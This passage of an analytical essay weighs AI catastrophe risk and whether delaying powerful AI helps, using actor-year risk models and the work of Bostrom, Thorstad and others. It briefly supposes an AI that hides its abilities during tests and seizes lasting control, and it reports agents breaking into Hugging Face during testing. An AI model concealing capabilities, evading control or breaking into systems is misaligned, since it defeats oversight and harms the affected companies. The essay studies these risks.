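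Defenders have several advantages against people who misuse today's models. They can test the same models to find out what attackers could do. Human attackers make mistakes, as the hacker in Addis Ababa did, and the police can arrest them. When a defence fails, society usually survives and can improve the defence.

A system much more capable than its defenders could take away all of these advantages. It might hide its abilities during tests or find a kind of attack that nobody had thought of. If it gained lasting control, people would have no chance to learn from the failure. Toner therefore limits her argument to misuse. She points out that people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of tools but none of adapting to machines smarter than themselves. She also doubts that buffers would be enough if AI progressed so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years.

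The usual reply is that defenders will have more and better AI than attackers. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) makes this argument against a well-known scenario in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone. If the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings by then. A forecast shouldn't assume that attackers can transform the physical world in a few years while defenders continue at today's pace.

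Buterin's objection is fair, but his reply depends on the second-strongest AI being on humanity's side and on people letting it act before the attack starts. The experience with Mythos Preview is a warning, because defenders had a better model for months and the backlog of repairs still grew. More capable AI might also do the maintainers' work, but people would then have to trust it to change critical software with much less human checking.

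The reply is also more convincing about many careless followers than about one mistake at the frontier. If a careless latecomer loses control of a system a year behind the frontier, defenders should have better AI and far more computing power. But if the leading developer loses control of the world's best system, defenders will have to rely on weaker AI.

### Critics of the catastrophe scenarios

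Some critics think people discussing these risks underestimate how hard it is to do anything in the physical world. In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers who have long criticised environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe ask people to check each step between an AI capability and a disaster. They expect the new risks to closely resemble old ones and to have familiar, fairly limited remedies. They also think attention to misalignment and extinction has distracted people from the more obvious danger that criminals and governments will misuse AI.

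They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models that have reasonable safeguards. They say every prominent incident happened while a company was training or deliberately testing a model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards and was running the agents in a poorly secured environment.

Their demand for detail is useful, because a story about catastrophe can easily leave out the months it would take to build a factory or get a laboratory method to work. But a test can still do harm, and Hugging Face was a real company. Safeguards on commercial products also offer little reassurance about open-weight models, whose safeguards users can often remove. An essay from RAND, an American research institute, argues that open models and millions of AI agents are already widespread and largely uncontrolled.

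The slow spread of technology also does less to protect people from attackers than from sudden unemployment. A company may take years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy regulators before using it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this point, even though they expect AI to change the economy slowly. Delays such as retraining and regulation also hold back the hospitals and small businesses that need protection, so slow adoption can be a reason to worry more about misuse.

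## Is delay worth anything if prevention fails in the end?

Chip controls, treaties and voluntary slowdowns like those some AI scientists called for in 2026 may only postpone the day when many actors can build catastrophic AI. The value of that delay depends on how long the danger lasts once it begins, and on what people do before then.

### The danger window

The danger window opens when some actor can build AI that could cause a catastrophe. It closes when safe methods or defences are good enough, and common enough, for the world to survive the remaining mistakes and attacks. AI Safety Fundamentals describes a similar gap between when somebody can build powerful AI and when somebody can build it safely. According to the same source, the risk should fall soon after the gap closes, because people will have less reason to deploy unsafe systems and safe AI may make the world more resilient.

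The total risk over the window depends on the number of actor-years, where one actor-year is one capable actor for one year. The formula for a single year still applies, with *A* actor-years in place of *N* actors:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴬ

Suppose, for illustration, that four actors are capable at first, the number doubles every year, and each has a 1% risk per year of causing a catastrophe. A five-year window then contains 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 124 actor-years, and the total risk is 71%. The table shows how different kinds of delay would change this risk.

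| What happens | Actor-years | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 124 | 71% |
| The window opens a year later and closes on the original date | 60 | 45% |
| It opens a year later and closes six months late | 92 | 60% |
| It opens and closes a year later | 124 | 71% |
| Only the first four actors wait a year | 120 | 70% |
| The number of actors stays at four for all five years | 20 | 18% |

A one-year delay with a fixed closing date removes more than half of the actor-years, because the world never reaches the year with 64 capable actors. Closing the window a year early would have the same effect. If the closing date also slips by a year, people get one more year before the danger starts but then face the same danger.

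Delaying only the leaders achieves very little in this example, since most of the risk comes from actors who arrive later. In reality, followers copy the leaders, so slowing the leaders would probably slow the followers somewhat.

The value of delay therefore depends on how people use the time. Maintainers can repair software and governments can stockpile protective equipment without access to a more dangerous AI system, so a delay need not postpone the date when these defenses are ready. Alignment research may be different. AI Safety Fundamentals points out that researchers may need risky systems as test beds before they can solve the safety problems. If so, delaying those systems would also delay the solution.

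If developers share a hidden flaw, the first few attempts may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the number of later actors matters much less than it would if developers failed independently. Delay then helps mainly by giving someone time to find the flaw before the first attempt.

### State risk and transition risk

The effect of delay also depends on whether the danger comes from being in a situation or from entering it. Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the philosopher Toby Ord used it in *The Precipice* (2020). A state risk grows with the time people are exposed to it. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, which Bostrom called a step risk, comes from moving into a new state. Its size depends on how people handle the transition, and not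 generally on how long the transition takes.

The entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk. That fits a world in which one developer builds the first superintelligence and the outcome is then settled. It fits less well if hundreds of actors can each try. Each attempt is a transition for the actor who makes it, but together the attempts are a continuing danger to everyone else. Widespread knowledge of how to build dangerous AI therefore creates a state risk, at least until defences improve.

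Slowing down can make a state risk worse. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a hazard rate, the risk of catastrophe at each moment. The area under the hazard curve is the cumulative risk, *X*, and the chance of survival is e⁻ˣ. In the danger-window example, *X* is about 1.25, which gives a 29% chance of survival.

If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. Faster progress therefore lowers the cumulative risk if the world is on its way to safety, and makes no difference if catastrophe is certain anyway. Stopping at a dangerous level is the worst choice, because the danger continues indefinitely. In the danger-window example, if everything moved at half speed once the window had opened, including the work that closes it, each stage would last twice as long. The window would then contain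 248 actor-years, and the risk would rise from 71% to 92%.

The result changes if safety improves over time regardless of how fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate is the level of technology, (1 + *t*)ᵏ, multiplied by a safety factor, (1 + *t*)⁻², that shrinks over time. A higher *k* means faster technological progress. For *k* below 1, the cumulative risk is 1/(1 − *k*), so the chance of survival is 37% if technology stands still (*k* = 0) and 14% at *k* = 0.5. At *k* = 1 or more, catastrophe is certain. Faster progress is dangerous in this case for the same reason that delay helps when the window has a fixed closing date.

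For transition risks, they find the effect of speed ambiguous. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, developing it later doesn't reduce that risk, and the only way to avoid it is never to develop the technology. If running many experiments at once makes each more dangerous, faster development increases the total risk.

In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against slowing all technology but a weaker one against delaying AI in particular, because they accept that slowing a dangerous technology while supporting a protective one may reduce risk more than changing the speed of both.

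A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected to a model of this kind, expecting that if growth stopped for 1,000 years, the hazard rate would drop almost to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangers. That seems right for dangers not yet invented, but not for ones people already know how to produce. A halt before anyone can build catastrophic AI could keep the world fairly safe for as long as it lasted, but if the weights of a catastrophic system were already public, people would remain exposed to it during the halt.

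### How much is one safer period worth?

Suppose the window never closes. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that lowering the risk in one period then has only modest value. He assumes that each century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is:

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries in expectation. If an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged, it is worth *f* × *v*, where *v* is the value of one century. Removing this century's risk therefore adds the value of one century, whether the risk was 20% or 2%.

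The same reasoning applies to years. If the danger can never end, a delay that makes one year completely safe is worth one more year of human life. That is far less than the astronomical value some philosophers attach to preventing extinction, a view Thorstad disputes. But a government might reasonably pay a lot to give everyone alive another year.

A permanent reduction in risk is worth more than a temporary one. In Thorstad's model, cutting the risk in every century by a fraction *f* is worth *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of one century and *r* is the risk per century. If the risk is 20% per century, halving it permanently is worth as much as five centuries, while halving it for one century is worth as much as half a century. So a delay that gives people time to install permanent defences could be worth much more than the added time alone.

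The main reply to Thorstad is that humanity is in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a low level. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase for the period in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. Thorstad accepts that this would change the result. If the perilous period lasts *N* centuries and the risk afterwards is *s*, the value of the action becomes:

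*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The first part is never worth more than one century. The second part is the extra chance of reaching the safe period, multiplied by that period's value. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries, for an action that cuts a 20% risk by a tenth for one century.

| Length of the perilous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
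|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend a lot on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, survival is so unlikely that the money is better spent on enjoying the time left.

The value of delaying dangerous AI depends heavily on whether the window closes. In the five-year example, if the closing date is fixed, a one-year delay raises the chance of reaching safety from 29% to 55%. If the period afterwards is long and good, that increase of 26 percentage points is worth much more than the extra year itself.

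### Can the risk fall if the knowledge remains?

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall fast enough. He finds that people who hope for greater wisdom rarely explain how wisdom would reduce the danger by that much. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but he doesn't expect a few colonists on Mars to stop a superintelligence that controlled the Earth.

Thorstad takes an economic argument more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Risk would first rise and then fall. He objects that an early version of this model treated consumption as the source of the danger, when most of it comes from technology, and that societies may not spend so sensibly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model answers his criticism, but their strongest results still depend on assuming good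 policy. That assumption is hard to meet when actors in many countries can cause a catastrophe, because the careful ones cannot set policy for the rest.

Permanent knowledge of how to build AI makes it harder to lower the yearly risk, but not impossible. People still know how to make the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, yet cheap substitutes and an international agreement have removed most of the danger. With AI, the risk from each actor has to fall faster than the number of actors rises. Suppose again that four actors each pose a 1% risk in the first year and the number of actors doubles every year. If better defences halve the risk from each actor every year, the combined risk stays at about 4% a year, and the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is about a third. If they instead cut each actor's risk to a quarter of the previous year's level, the combined risk halves each year,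 and the total over all time is about 8%.

AI itself might bring about such a fall. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage the risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) suggests a less drastic role for AI, in which an aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. Nielsen argues that superintelligence would make dangerous technologies easier to create, which is a reason to expect the risk to rise instead.

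AI seems the most likely cause of a rapid fall in risk, because few other things could improve defences everywhere within years. But it can do this only if people can trust the systems that run the defences. A delay that makes the first powerful systems more trustworthy may therefore reduce the risk long after the delay ends.

### What delay costs people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper makes the most detailed case against a long delay. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

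He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it and would have 1,400 if it worked, the life expectancy of someone whose risk of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

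Most people who want a delay don't want it to last forever, so Bostrom also calculates the best time to launch. Let *p*₀ be the risk from launching today, *g* the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is:

*t* = (1/*g*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *g*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives these results:

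| Yearly fall in the risk from launching | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longest when the initial risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if the work is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Bostrom finds that caring less about the distant future, or being more averse to risk, generally lengthens the best delay without changing this pattern much.

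Bostrom's death rate makes waiting look worse than it is. He assumes a constant rate of 1/40, which means that 2.5% of people die each year. The actual figure is about 62 million deaths, or 0.75% of the world's population, because most people are not yet old. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best choice under Bostrom's assumption is to launch after eight months, at a risk of about 19%. With the actual death rate, the same reasoning implies waiting until the risk has fallen to about 6%. That would take roughly a decade, though the wait would be somewhat shorter as the population aged.

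### Replies to Bostrom

The calculation counts only people who are already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects that this leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom had emphasised in earlier work. Haggstrom also thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

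Bostrom acknowledges the first limitation in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he explains that he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk but might never finish it. He also notes that his 2003 work shows that very long delays can be best if future people count and the delay lowers existential risk. The 2026 result is therefore a reason to give the sick and the old some weight, but it can't settle the decision for anyone who also cares about future people.

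Consent would not remove the conflict between people alive now. As Bostrom points out, people who are old, ill or very poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose if it fails. A majority could still vote for a delay that takes away their best chance of a longer life.

People's attitude to risk also matters when the benefit is wealth instead of a longer life. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who can get faster economic growth by accepting some risk of extinction. If the planner's risk aversion is above 1 on a standard economic scale, extra wealth soon adds so little that the planner accepts almost no risk, however fast the growth. At 1 or below, the planner accepts much more risk. So the economic benefits of AI are a strong argument against delay only for people who keep benefiting greatly from additional wealth.

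### Other risks, accumulated chips and lost leads

Delay also leaves people exposed to dangers that better AI might have prevented, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares these dangers with the risk from AI itself. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of this background risk. For example, if a launch has a 90% chance of going well and the yearly risk from everything else is 0.2%, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than about 0.18 percentage points.

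This rule allows long delays if civilisation is otherwise fairly safe, because it ignores ordinary deaths. Binder was still surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. He adds that selfish actors would accept larger risks, so giving them better safety methods might sometimes lead them to launch when they would otherwise have waited.

A pause in training can also increase later risk if chips and algorithms keep improving. If training costs kept falling about 3.6-fold a year, a developer could do about 13 times as much with the same budget after a two-year pause. Progress could then be abrupt, leaving people less time to learn from weaker systems.

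*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of Ord's views, explains that a laboratory a year behind usually stays about a year behind when progress is steady, but a sudden acceleration could put the leader the equivalent of many years ahead. It adds that gradual progress gives governments visible evidence of danger, which makes them more likely to agree on limits.

Bostrom's extreme case is a pause that lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware. In the danger-window example, if a pause ended with 64 capable actors instead of four and closing the window still took five years, there would be 1,984 actor-years and a catastrophe would be almost certain. Limits on chips and research, like those in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, are meant to prevent this build-up.

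Finally, work may move to less careful actors. Suppose a one-year delay reduces the window to 60 actor-years, but the developers who take over have a yearly risk of 2% instead of 1%. The total risk is then 70%, almost the same as with no delay.

### When a pause would help most

Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after someone has built AGI but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could study the actual system, test it under restrictions and use it to help with their work. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, followed by diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at this stage is between a few months and a few years. He advises moving quickly to AGI and then being ready to slow down before deploying it widely.

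Bostrom's models have a single decision-maker who can stop at the right moment. When there are many developers, going fast brings forward the date when all of them can build dangerous AI, and none can promise that the others will stop. Bostrom recognises this difficulty. A leading developer can pause until a competitor catches up, which avoids the need for a new authority and keeps the pause from becoming permanent, but he thinks any current lead is only a few months. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, the two countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

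A late pause would also do little for defences that take years to build, such as cleaner air in public buildings. An earlier delay would help those more, even if alignment researchers learned less from each month of it.
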